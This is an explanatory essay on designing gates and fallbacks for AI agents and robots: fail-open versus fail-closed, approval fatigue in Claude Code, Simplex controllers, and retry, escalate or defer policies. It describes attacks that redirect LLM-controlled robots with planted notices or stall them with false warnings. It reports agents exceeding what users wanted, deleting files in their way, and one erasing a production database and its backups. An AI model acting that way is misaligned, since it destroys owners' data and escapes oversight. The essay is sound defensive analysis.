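The redundancy formulas assume that gate faults and harmful actions occur independently, so that a gate out of order 1% of the time misses 1% of harmful actions. They don't cover an attacker who can cause the fault, because the attacker will time the harmful actions to occur during it. Spare gates help only if the attacker can't break them in the same way.

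A company that bypasses its own gate during an outage may also be running without a protection it thinks it has, until someone reverses the change. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had made emergency changes, including who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

This objection is strongest where an attacker would gain something valuable. If Cloudflare's login service had failed open in November, strangers could have entered companies' internal applications. The worst result of the bot filter failing open would have been some unwanted traffic for a few hours, so Cloudflare reasonably chose differently for the two.

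### Triggering the stop on purpose

Failing closed has a matching weakness, because an attacker who can trigger the stop can do harm without getting any action approved. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes this problem for robots controlled by a language model. An attacker who keeps feeding such a robot false but plausible warnings can keep it standing still. The robot hits nobody and breaks no safety rule, but the work doesn't get done.

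Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that must bring medicine to a nurses' station by 2:30 p.m. In a corridor, its camera picks up a notice directing all deliveries to a different station. The notice might be genuine, out of date or an attack. They propose two gates, one that checks whether an action is physically safe and another that checks whether it belongs to the task the operator signed. The robot acts only if the action passes both. In 240 trials with simulated attacks, the language models followed the attacker's change of plan 109 times, and the second gate rejected all 109 actions.

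Those results are preliminary. Rejecting the wrong delivery also doesn't get the medicine to the right place. If the robot stops in the corridor and waits for instructions until 3 p.m., the attacker has delayed the medicine without redirecting it. Two gates that can each block an action also give an attacker two ways to cause a stop. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend measuring safety, authorization and completed tasks separately, so that a robot doesn't look secure merely because it has stopped.

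An attacker can exploit false stops at the retailer too. Suppose clerks spend five minutes on each blocked action, so that 100 blocked actions a day take them a little over eight hours. An attacker who submits 1,000 claims doubtful enough to be blocked adds more than 80 hours of work. Genuine customers whose refunds the gate has blocked then wait for days, even though the attacker receives no money. The retailer could limit how many claims a new account can make, or review claims from established customers first.

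Restricting who can trigger a stop would also help, but it can delay a stop that is needed. A factory's emergency stop button works because anyone nearby can press it. A password would keep out pranksters, but it would also slow down a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the machine. The case for checking who ordered a stop is stronger when the stop can do more harm, particularly with a kill switch for an AI model that thousands of companies use. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that such a switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the concern is reasonable, since one stop order would affect all the companies using the model at once,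 as a shared fault would.

For refunds, failing closed is usually still the better protection, because an attacker who breaks the gate can then cause only delays. Neither option is safe for the drone, because an attacker who breaks its gate may be able to send false commands to the motors if it fails open, and can make the drone fall if it fails closed.

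## What do people do when a gate stops urgent work?

When the retailer's gate blocks a hundred good actions and one harmful one, the clerks deal with a hundred annoyed customers but don't see the theft the gate prevented. Each false stop gives a clerk an immediate problem, such as an argument or a missed target, while most of the benefit of the gate goes to the retailer.

Experience makes bypassing the gate more tempting. If 1% of blocked actions are harmful, a clerk who pushes ten of them through has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. The clerk may correctly conclude that the gate is usually wrong, even though it saves the retailer money overall.

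Urgency adds to the pressure to release a blocked refund unchecked, and sometimes the clerk is right to do it. On the earlier figures, delaying a valid refund costs the retailer 20 cents an hour, while releasing a blocked $500 refund unchecked costs $5 on average. After about 25 hours, the delay costs more. That point comes much sooner if the customer has to pay rent in the morning.

### Machine guards in German factories

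Factory workers sometimes disable, or "defeat", a machine's guard so that the machine will run without it. A study published in 2006 by Germany's industrial accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now called DGUV, collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and companies' own safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of protective devices on machines were out of action, permanently or some of the time. The companies' safety specialists estimated just under a third. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody counted the devices.

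Of the questionnaire answers about why people did it, 43% concerned time: 22% were about working faster, 14% about pressure to perform and 7% about higher output. Convenience was another common answer.

Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire on 202 cases that they found on factory visits or that staff pointed out. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average. More than 80% of the operators didn't feel unsafe. Operators rated the danger of their machines at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while the safety professionals rated it at 4.2. The study attributes this gap to experience, because workers who repeatedly see nothing go wrong come to believe that nothing ever will. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near misses had happened on these machines, although the defeated device was not necessarily the only cause.

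Among machines whose guards workers had defeated for automatic running or setup, roughly 30% to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Companies tolerated defeating guards in almost 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%. When workers had defeated a guard for one particular task, it was still defeated in 69% of cases when the machine went back to automatic running.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. In wood and metalworking, the estimate was 39.6%. The overall figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier study asked about devices, while this one asked about machines and covered more industries. Still, 57% of respondents thought the practice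 had become less common over the past decade, and only 19% thought it was more common. The survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so they may not be typical.

The newer survey also suggests that workers are most likely to defeat the guards that hinder their work most. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that must be shut before the machine will start. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder the work less. Troubleshooting, when the machine is already malfunctioning, most often led workers to defeat a guard, followed by setup and repair.

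The injuries are hard to count, but EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

### Designing out the reason

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, calls for designers to work out in advance why somebody would want to defeat an interlock. The 2024 edition has a clause on reducing that motivation. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a safety equipment maker, describes the method as it stood in an earlier edition.

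The designer lists every task that people do on the machine, including unusual ones such as clearing a blockage. For each task, the designer records which operating modes permit it and whether a worker can do it without defeating the guard. The designer then rates what the worker would gain by defeating the guard, from nothing to a substantial benefit, under headings such as speed, visibility and physical effort. If there is an incentive, the designer first tries to remove it, for example by adding a slow mode for setting up. The designer tries to make the guard harder to defeat only if that fails.

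The retailer could assess its refund gate in the same way, with these invented entries:

| Task | Can staff do it with the gate working? | Gain from getting round the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a $50 refund | Yes, no approval needed | None |
| Pay a $500 refund at noon | Yes, a manager answers within ten minutes | Minor |
| Pay a $500 refund at 3 a.m. to a stranded traveller | No, no manager is on duty | Substantial |
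| Correct 400 refunds after a pricing error | Yes, but one at a time | Substantial |

The designer should expect trouble with the cases in the last two rows. A manager on call at night would deal with one, and a way to approve all 400 corrections as a single batch would deal with the other. Neither change would weaken the rule for ordinary refunds.

According to ISO's 2007 amendment to the standard's first edition, removing people's reason to defeat a guard can prevent defeat altogether. Making the guard harder to defeat leaves that reason in place, and someone who has a reason to defeat it every day has plenty of time to work out how.

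Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery*, expanded the method by collecting 72 incentives to bypass safeguards from earlier research and building a tool that rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high. Five safety practitioners at four companies in Quebec applied the tool to 18 machines and reported 82% satisfaction with it. Their satisfaction doesn't show whether workers left more guards in place afterwards.

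### Deciding before the emergency

Some armed forces build an override into the equipment. A **battle short** is a switch that keeps a machine running when its protective devices would otherwise shut it down. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes one that keeps an overheating computer powered. Crews usually need this switch only in battle.

*TM 9-6115-730-10*, the manual for a 200-kilowatt army generator, describes a covered switch that overrides every protective device except those for excessive speed and short circuits. The emergency stop still works. The switch must be off when the generator starts, and the manual warns that continued use can damage the generator. *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* describes a similar function on a generator for a radar system. During certain phases of the radar's operation, the generator keeps running despite faults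 such as low oil pressure or overheating, but an overload or a wrong frequency still shuts it down.

Low oil pressure is also the fault that shut down Viking Sky's engines. A battle short would have let the captain risk an engine to try to save the ship. Civilian engineers sometimes make the same choice for fire sprinkler pumps, which then run without their usual protection once the alarm sounds, because the building matters more than the pump.

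The designers decided in advance which protections were dispensable, so an operator under fire only has to decide whether the emergency justifies using the switch. The retailer could build its override the same way. A clerk might be able to lift the $200 limit for a stranded traveller, but not the rule that the order must exist.

American nuclear weapon designers work to an "always/never" requirement: a weapon must always work when the proper authority has ordered its use, and must never detonate otherwise. A **permissive action link** serves the "never" half. It is a lock inside the weapon that prevents the crew from arming it without a code that higher command must release. In National Security Action Memorandum 160 of June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

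A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, keeps the weapon unusable if the code doesn't arrive, even in a war, and the crew is not supposed to have any way round it. The lock cannot ensure that the weapon will always work when its use is ordered, so the armed forces need other measures for that, such as spare communication links and alternative commanders who can release the code. For decades the US Navy's missile submarines had no permissive action links, largely because a submarine out of contact might never have received a code. The Navy instead required several officers to act together.

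Wrecking a generator is acceptable if it keeps a radar on in battle, so a battle short lets the crew override the generator's safety shutoffs. The lock on a nuclear weapon has no such override because nothing would justify an unauthorized nuclear explosion. Most gates on AI actions guard against harms much closer in severity to a wrecked generator than to a nuclear explosion, although a gate on a power grid or a weapon might not.

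### Do people read what they approve?

In its original default mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. This is in effect a gate operated by a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

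Das cites the 93% figure in his protocol and argues that someone who approves that often is not really authorizing each act. The approval rate alone can't show that. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads every word should approve 99% of them. A user who rejects 7% may be rejecting the wrong ones. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands were dangerous and checking whether people noticed.

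Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment, and the vendor replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

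That is good evidence that people stop reading. It probably overstates the problem at work, because the testers weren't risking their own files as programmers do. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because the company used it to justify replacing most human approvals with an AI checker, which it calls auto mode.

The format of an approval request seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users must reject plans as a matter of taste, since they can dislike a plan that is safe. But the rejections show that people read plans, which come less often and describe something the user cares about.

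### A gate with no override

There is a good argument for giving a hardware gate no override. A thief who can't satisfy the gate's rules may still persuade a tired clerk to override them, and the testers' record suggests that this would often work.

But even when a gate has no override, its owner still decides what it covers, so some of the pressure leads to looser limits. After a few calls at 3 a.m., the retailer's manager might raise the limit from $200 to $2,000, and the gate would stop much less.

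Many users of Claude Code have done something similar. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some rules were narrow, but 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run arbitrary code, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A user who writes one to avoid a harmless interruption may later permit a dangerous command without seeing it.

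People also use routes the gate doesn't cover. A clerk who can't release a refund may issue store credit instead. In auto mode, Anthropic's checker is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This is sensible because it forces the user to act deliberately, but the action can still happen. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point warns that users may get round protection that interrupts work too readily.

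Finally, people can stop using the system that has the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking about every command "a safe default", but that default is safe only for people who keep it. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two occasions when a company called him in to review a machine that its protective devices had made unusable. The retailer could likewise switch its agent off and have clerks pay refunds by hand. That would be an improvement if the agent was unreliable, but not if the clerks worked from a spreadsheet without checks.

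These users could relax their gate with a few keystrokes, so the figures don't show how many people would go to more trouble to get around one. A permissive action link works partly because a weapon's crew can't rewrite the policy or switch to a weapon that has no lock. A retailer's manager, like almost anyone who buys a gate for an AI agent, has far more freedom.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

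Gating fewer actions is the best-supported way to keep people from bypassing a gate. In the earlier example, limiting the retailer's gate to irreversible actions cut false stops from 100 a day to two, which would remove most of the clerks' reason to get round it. In the German surveys, workers also defeated safety devices less often when the devices hindered them less. But none of this evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed a machine and then counted defeated guards, so workers may leave light barriers alone for some other reason, such as that they are harder to disable.

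Auto mode is a partial test of the idea. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's own project without a check. An AI checker screens all other actions, and auto mode normally prompts the user only after the checker has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic found that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the paid testers, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

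Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with human approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Some urgent cases will remain, and the retailer needs an override for them. Indirect evidence supports putting a time limit on it. Most of the German workers who had defeated a guard for one task never restored it, although respondents thought that 90% of defeats were quick to reverse. An override that expires after an hour doesn't depend on anyone remembering to end it. But it could expire during the emergency, so the clerk needs a warning and a quick way to renew it.

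The argument for logging rests mostly on professional judgement. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance for chemical plants, asks whether a company has a set procedure for approving and reviewing each bypass. It also warns that a bypass with no bad consequences can give staff a false sense of security. A log would at least show the retailer which rules its clerks override most. If they override the same rule fifty times a month and every refund is valid, the retailer should change the rule. If nobody reviews the log, it can only help to assign blame afterwards.

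Managers also have to act on what they learn about defeated safeguards. DGUV's respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines in companies whose managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% in other companies. The tolerance may have caused the difference, or managers may have been more tolerant where the machines were hard to use.

Requiring two people to approve an override is a plausible safeguard against a dishonest clerk, who would need an accomplice, but it helps less with inattention. If each approver independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, two would catch about 25%. Real approvers aren't independent, because each may assume the other has read the request. Pairing a person with a machine doesn't necessarily help much either. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

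Finding a second approver also takes time, and overrides are needed most when time is short. The retailer can keep two managers on call for a stranded traveller. That wouldn't help the delivery drone, because if a faulty gate cut its motors, it would hit the street before anyone could understand the alarm.

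## What can a system do instead of halting?

If a gate can only pass or block commands to the drone's motors, neither option is good. It could instead replace a command with one from a fallback controller that flies the drone safely but does little else. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

### A simple controller in reserve

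Simplex has two controllers and a monitor. On the drone, the complex controller is the AI system, which plans routes and flies them well but is too complicated for anyone to verify completely. The fallback controller can only brake, hover, follow a stored route and land, so engineers can work out in advance what it will do. The AI system normally flies the drone. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the fallback could still bring the drone to safety after the next command. If it could, the monitor passes the command to the motors; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

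Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight-control software and a simpler backup based on the 747's. Airlines had flown the 747 for decades. The new software had to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup could handle.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for the drone to stop. Suppose the drone is flying towards a building at 15 metres a second, and the fallback can slow it by 3 metres a second every second. The braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, which gives 37.5 metres. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 3 metres, and the designer might add 5 metres for errors in its measured position. The monitor must start the switch when the building is still 45.5 metres away. If the drone is flying at 5 metres a second, about 10 metres is enough.

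A gate that only enforced a rule such as "stay 10 metres from walls" would act too late. If the fast drone started braking as hard as it could 10 metres from the wall, it would still hit it at about 46 kilometres an hour.

A drone's position and speed are recoverable if the fallback can bring it to safety from there. The drone takes off in a recoverable state. The monitor passes a command from the AI system only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback flies the drone, which by definition keeps it recoverable. The drone is therefore recoverable after every step, so no series of commands from the AI system can cause a crash, even if nobody understands how the system chooses them.

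That conclusion holds only if the numbers behind it are accurate. If rain or a heavy parcel cuts the deceleration from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 56 metres to stop, and a monitor using the old figure will switch too late. A designer can use the lowest plausible deceleration instead, but the AI system then has to fly more slowly near buildings.

Simplex also helps when the gate itself breaks. An engineer can build the switch so that the fallback takes over whenever the monitor stops sending a signal. The gate still fails closed towards the AI system, whose commands no longer reach the motors, but the drone hovers instead of falling. For this to work, the fallback needs its own route to the motors and a power supply that the gate's failure doesn't cut.

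### When the drone loses its radio link

A drone that loses its radio link can keep flying under the control of its onboard computer. But nobody can approve its actions or call it back, so the designer has to decide beforehand what it will do. Many commercial drones let the owner choose between hovering, landing on the spot and returning to the take-off point.

Suppose the delivery drone loses its radio link 4 kilometres from its depot, with ten minutes of charge left. Many breaks in a radio link are short, so the drone's fallback is to hover and wait first. At 12 metres a second the flight home takes about five and a half minutes, landing takes another minute, and the designer wants a minute in reserve. The drone therefore has to leave after roughly two and a half minutes, whether or not the link has come back.

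If a headwind slows the drone to 8 metres a second, the flight home takes more than eight minutes. The drone can no longer get back with a minute in reserve, so it should fly to a nearer landing site straight away. The monitor also has to keep checking during normal flight that the drone can get back with that reserve. Otherwise the AI system could fly it somewhere the fallback can't bring it back from.

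Each of these responses can go wrong. Landing on the spot may put the drone on a busy road. A drone following a stored route home at a fixed height may hit a newly erected crane. Interference that blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation, and then the drone can't navigate home and may have to descend slowly using a downward-facing camera.

An automatic return can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from flying back to base by itself as it should have, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

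### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has used a protective system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is for pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot does nothing and the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then gives back control.

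In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up while he was recovering. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is stronger evidence than any of the AI designs has, because each rescue involved a real aircraft heading for the ground. But the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed.

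Its designers worried a great deal about needless pull-ups. They ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to pull up, and the pilot can override it. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it switched on.

The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of copying Auto GCAS carelessly. MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, was also a protective system that responded with a manoeuvre, and people died when it acted on a false reading from one sensor. A manoeuvre requires accurate information just when something has gone wrong. Auto GCAS relies on its map and the aircraft's known position, and pulling up can't save an aircraft that is too slow to climb.

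### Emergency actions approved in advance

Robots controlled by language models seldom have a verified fallback like the drone's. Chepuri and Srivastava propose something more modest for their gate, AuthGuard-R, which they tested for hospital robots and other machines. It fails closed for every ordinary action, so the robot does not carry out the action if a signature is invalid, a mission has expired, the information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking program crashes. The gate reports the reason and may send the operator a request for clarification or a newly signed mission.

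Under a separate emergency policy, the operator can approve a small set of actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. The robot may use each action only under narrow conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava also rule out sending the language model's commands straight to the motors when the gate is down.

The conditions matter because none of these actions is always safe. A robot arm pressing a worker against a wall should release its force, but one holding an engine block over a worker should not. A hospital robot can stop in most corridors, but not in front of a fire door. Whoever writes the policy has to consider these cases in advance because there won't be time during an emergency.

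In the trials, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the people who wrote the policy left out that condition, so the gate let the robot return when it shouldn't have. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Chepuri and Srivastava report testing AuthGuard-R only on ordinary actions, not emergency ones, and none of the work took place on a real robot or in a full simulator. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions in a small hand-built test, which at least shows that it doesn't refuse everything. They list an emergency controller among the parts that must be trustworthy, but a buyer would still need to know whether that controller can control the motors when the gate has crashed.

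### No hover for office work

Simplex needs a model that predicts what each command will do, a definition of harm that a computer can check, and a simple controller that can reach safety from every permitted state. Engineers can supply all three for a drone near a building, but not for an AI agent that answers email, edits files and orders stock, because nobody has a reliable model of how customers, suppliers and colleagues will react. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) makes a similar point about Simplex-family designs, which enforce rules in an environment that somebody has modelled.

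Suppose the retailer's agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new system, and the gate fails after 6,000. If the agent stops, customers' records are split between two systems. Going back to the old system would lose the orders placed on the new one since the move began, and finishing the move requires the agent that the gate has blocked. According to ETN, the security company Check Point lists a half-finished software migration among the consequences of switching an agent off, along with abandoned service requests and reports.

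Some parts of the job can have a fallback. Databases have long been able to group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent moves each account as one group, a failure leaves every account wholly in one system. The retailer can also delay outgoing emails by ten minutes and keep the old version of every file. But an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, and somebody has to provide a way to undo each new kind of action the agent learns to take.

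### Retry, escalate, defer or stop

For work without a verified fallback, a gate can still do more than refuse. Zabolotnii proposes a runtime assurance contract, a written policy that fixes what an agent must do when a required check fails or gives no answer. High scores on other measures can't make up for a failed check. The action stays blocked, and the contract determines what happens next:

- **Retry** repeats a step after the agent has corrected something.
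- **Switch** passes the job to a different model or tool that the policy allows.
- **Escalate** asks a qualified person to decide.
- **Defer** keeps the process in a safe state and waits.
- **Stop** ends that line of action.

The choice depends on which check failed. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. Asking a clinician to approve that order would waste the clinician's time, so the agent first fetches the current list. It then escalates to a clinician, who must approve the order.

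For the $500 refund, the agent could retry if the order database was briefly unavailable, and escalate to a manager if the amount was above its limit. If no manager was on duty, it would defer the refund until morning. If the order had never existed, it would stop.

A system can let an agent correct a rejected request, but limit the number of retries so that the agent can't keep trying until something gets through. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, the gate returns an error explaining what is wrong with a request, such as a missing customer number, and lets the agent try again up to a set limit. After that, it blocks the request permanently and alerts a person, who gets the full history.

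Zabolotnii treats people as a limited resource. The contract specifies who may approve an action and by when, and accounts for how many cases are already waiting. If nobody qualified can answer in time, the agent must defer or stop, and silence never counts as approval. An approval lapses if the facts behind it change before the action takes effect.

Under these rules, the system would have detected that Waymo's remote operators were overloaded during the San Francisco blackout, but the junctions would have stayed blocked, because a car whose action is deferred is still stopped in the road. Deferring is safe only if the process has a safe state to wait in. The contract makes somebody responsible for the safe fallback, but that person still has to find one.

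Zabolotnii mainly tested whether the contract blocks the right actions, using 174 invented cases in which an AI agent tried to change a code file. The contract allows a change only if every check passes. A rival rule added up risk scores and blocked a change only when the total was too high. With its example settings, the rival rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. After Zabolotnii adjusted the rival rule in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the contract in every case.

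A harder test used 124 cases written by another company's AI model, which had not seen the rules. The contract let through 35 of the 79 changes it should have blocked, because it had no check for the problems they contained. In a separate set of 24 invented episodes, its decisions on all 72 attempted actions matched those of two AI judges, but so did a competing design's. These tests don't show that patients or customers would do better under the contract, and Zabolotnii doesn't claim that they do.

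### Offering a blocked agent another way

Check Point proposes redirecting agents, which it calls agentic steering. It says an agent hijacked by an outsider should be stopped at once. It considers agents that are too determined to finish their task far more common. Such an agent might delete files that are in its way. The security system compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to suggest a safe alternative.

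In Check Point's own experiment, suggesting an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no protection. ETN reported these results without figures, and noted that the experiment was run in a research environment and did not measure a commercial product's performance. The experiment is weak evidence without the number of trials, the types of attack or the size of the differences, and Check Point has a commercial interest in the result.

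*Environment Steering*, a paper by university researchers (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that tracks where an agent's data comes from and where it goes. When a planned action breaks a rule, the system gives the agent feedback specific to that rule and situation. On AgentDyn, a set of test tasks for agents, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than without any defence.

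*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a far less encouraging result for a gate that also explains its refusals. Across six types of work, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 60.2% without the gate to 24.3% with it, and in travel, finance and law it fell to zero. The gate did improve security, reducing the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% and of indirect attacks from 15.4% to 4.5%.

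The tests differ too much to compare directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that an explanation helps only if there is a permitted route to the goal. In the medical tests, which are not among the six types of work, the gate refused to let agents register patients, and the agents completed only 0.3% of legitimate tasks. Similarly, if a coding error makes the retailer's gate reject every order number, explaining the rejection won't get anyone a refund.

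Companies already sell products based on this idea. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) describes a product that tells a blocked agent which policy it broke and can suggest an alternative written by the customer's administrators. Airlock Digital claims that this gets the agent to the right outcome on its first retry, but the announcement includes no test results. The company also argues that blocking alone can make things worse because agents look for other ways to reach their goal, which Ray raised as a theoretical possibility.

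An explanation can also help an attacker. If the gate replies that a refund exceeded the $200 limit, a thief who controls the agent knows to ask for $199. The retailer could give the agent a general reason and keep the details in a log for its staff. That would make honest mistakes harder to correct, so it makes most sense for rules that someone would profit from evading.

### Five actions when the gate cannot decide

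The table gives a reasonable response for each of five actions if the gate has failed or cannot reach a decision. The entries are starting points that a designer would have to adjust to the particular machine, patient or business.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | How long is inaction harmless? | What should happen | What can go wrong with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $500 refund | Partly, if the bank can recover the money | Hours, sometimes days | Hold it, ask a manager, then defer until morning | The customer needs the money tonight |
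| Delete a database | Only from a separate, working backup | Usually weeks | Block it until a person approves | Old data stays where a thief could steal it |
| Fly a drone | Not after a crash | About a tenth of a second | Switch to the fallback controller, then hover, return or land | The fallback fails or lands in a bad place |
| Move a robot arm holding a load | Not after the load falls on someone | As long as the brakes and gripper hold | Stop moving, keep the grip and call a person | The arm is already crushing somebody |
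| Infuse a drug | Usually not, though some drugs have antidotes | Minutes to hours, depending on the drug | Follow a rule set for that drug and patient, and alert a nurse | The patient's condition has changed |

A late refund is a less serious mistake than a wrong one, by the earlier threshold. Telling the customer about the delay also helps, because a customer who needs the money for rent can then say so. The retailer needs a manager on call for those cases, and that manager may start approving requests without reading them.

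Deleting a database is the clearest case for failing closed. TechInformed reported that an agent erased the entire production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. That was too fast for a supervisor to step in. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that regenerating a model's answer does not reverse a deletion, but delaying a deletion rarely hurts anyone. The main exception is data that the retailer must erase by a legal deadline, and a person can do that in the remaining days. A retailer could also have the agent move data to a locked archive instead of deleting it, but somebody then has to empty the archive.

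The drone is the opposite case. Without power it falls too fast for any person to help, so only an automatic fallback will do.

A robot arm that keeps hold of its load can wait much longer, and a person can later guide it to a place where it can put the load down. An exception for an arm that is crushing somebody requires a sensor that can tell a person from a stuck part.

Even a single machine, such as a drug infusion pump, may need several rules, because a rule that is safe for one drug can be dangerous for another. Some intensive care patients need a continuous infusion of a drug that maintains their blood pressure and wears off within minutes. Their pump should usually continue at the last rate a clinician approved, refuse any increase and sound an alarm. An opioid painkiller can stop a patient's breathing, so a pump delivering one should stop and sound an alarm if it can't confirm that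 the patient is breathing normally.

### The price of a fallback

A fallback controller may sit unused for months, so a fault in it can stay hidden. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 delivery drones, gates break and cut the motors 100 times a year. If each drone has a fallback that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, and the owner tests it once a year, the fallback will be out of order about 1% of the time, and the fleet will have about one crash a year instead of 100. If the drones fly on the fallback for a minute every morning, the faults that this test can reveal would cause a crash only once in several hundred years.

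Testing doesn't help if one fault disables both the gate and the fallback. If 5% of gate failures come from a power fault that also stops the fallback, the fleet will have five more crashes a year no matter how often the owner tests. A separate battery would prevent those crashes, but it adds weight and cost and needs testing too.

Fallbacks also give people new ways to cause trouble. Somebody who can trigger the drone's fallback at will can keep it from delivering anything, and if it always returns by the same route, they know where to wait for it. Emergency actions that need no fresh approval are another weak point. If the AI system can declare the emergency itself, it can use every action on the list even when it has misjudged the situation or been hijacked. The emergency signal should therefore come from something the system doesn't control, such as a battery gauge wired directly to the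 gate, and the list should contain only actions that the owner could tolerate at the wrong moment.
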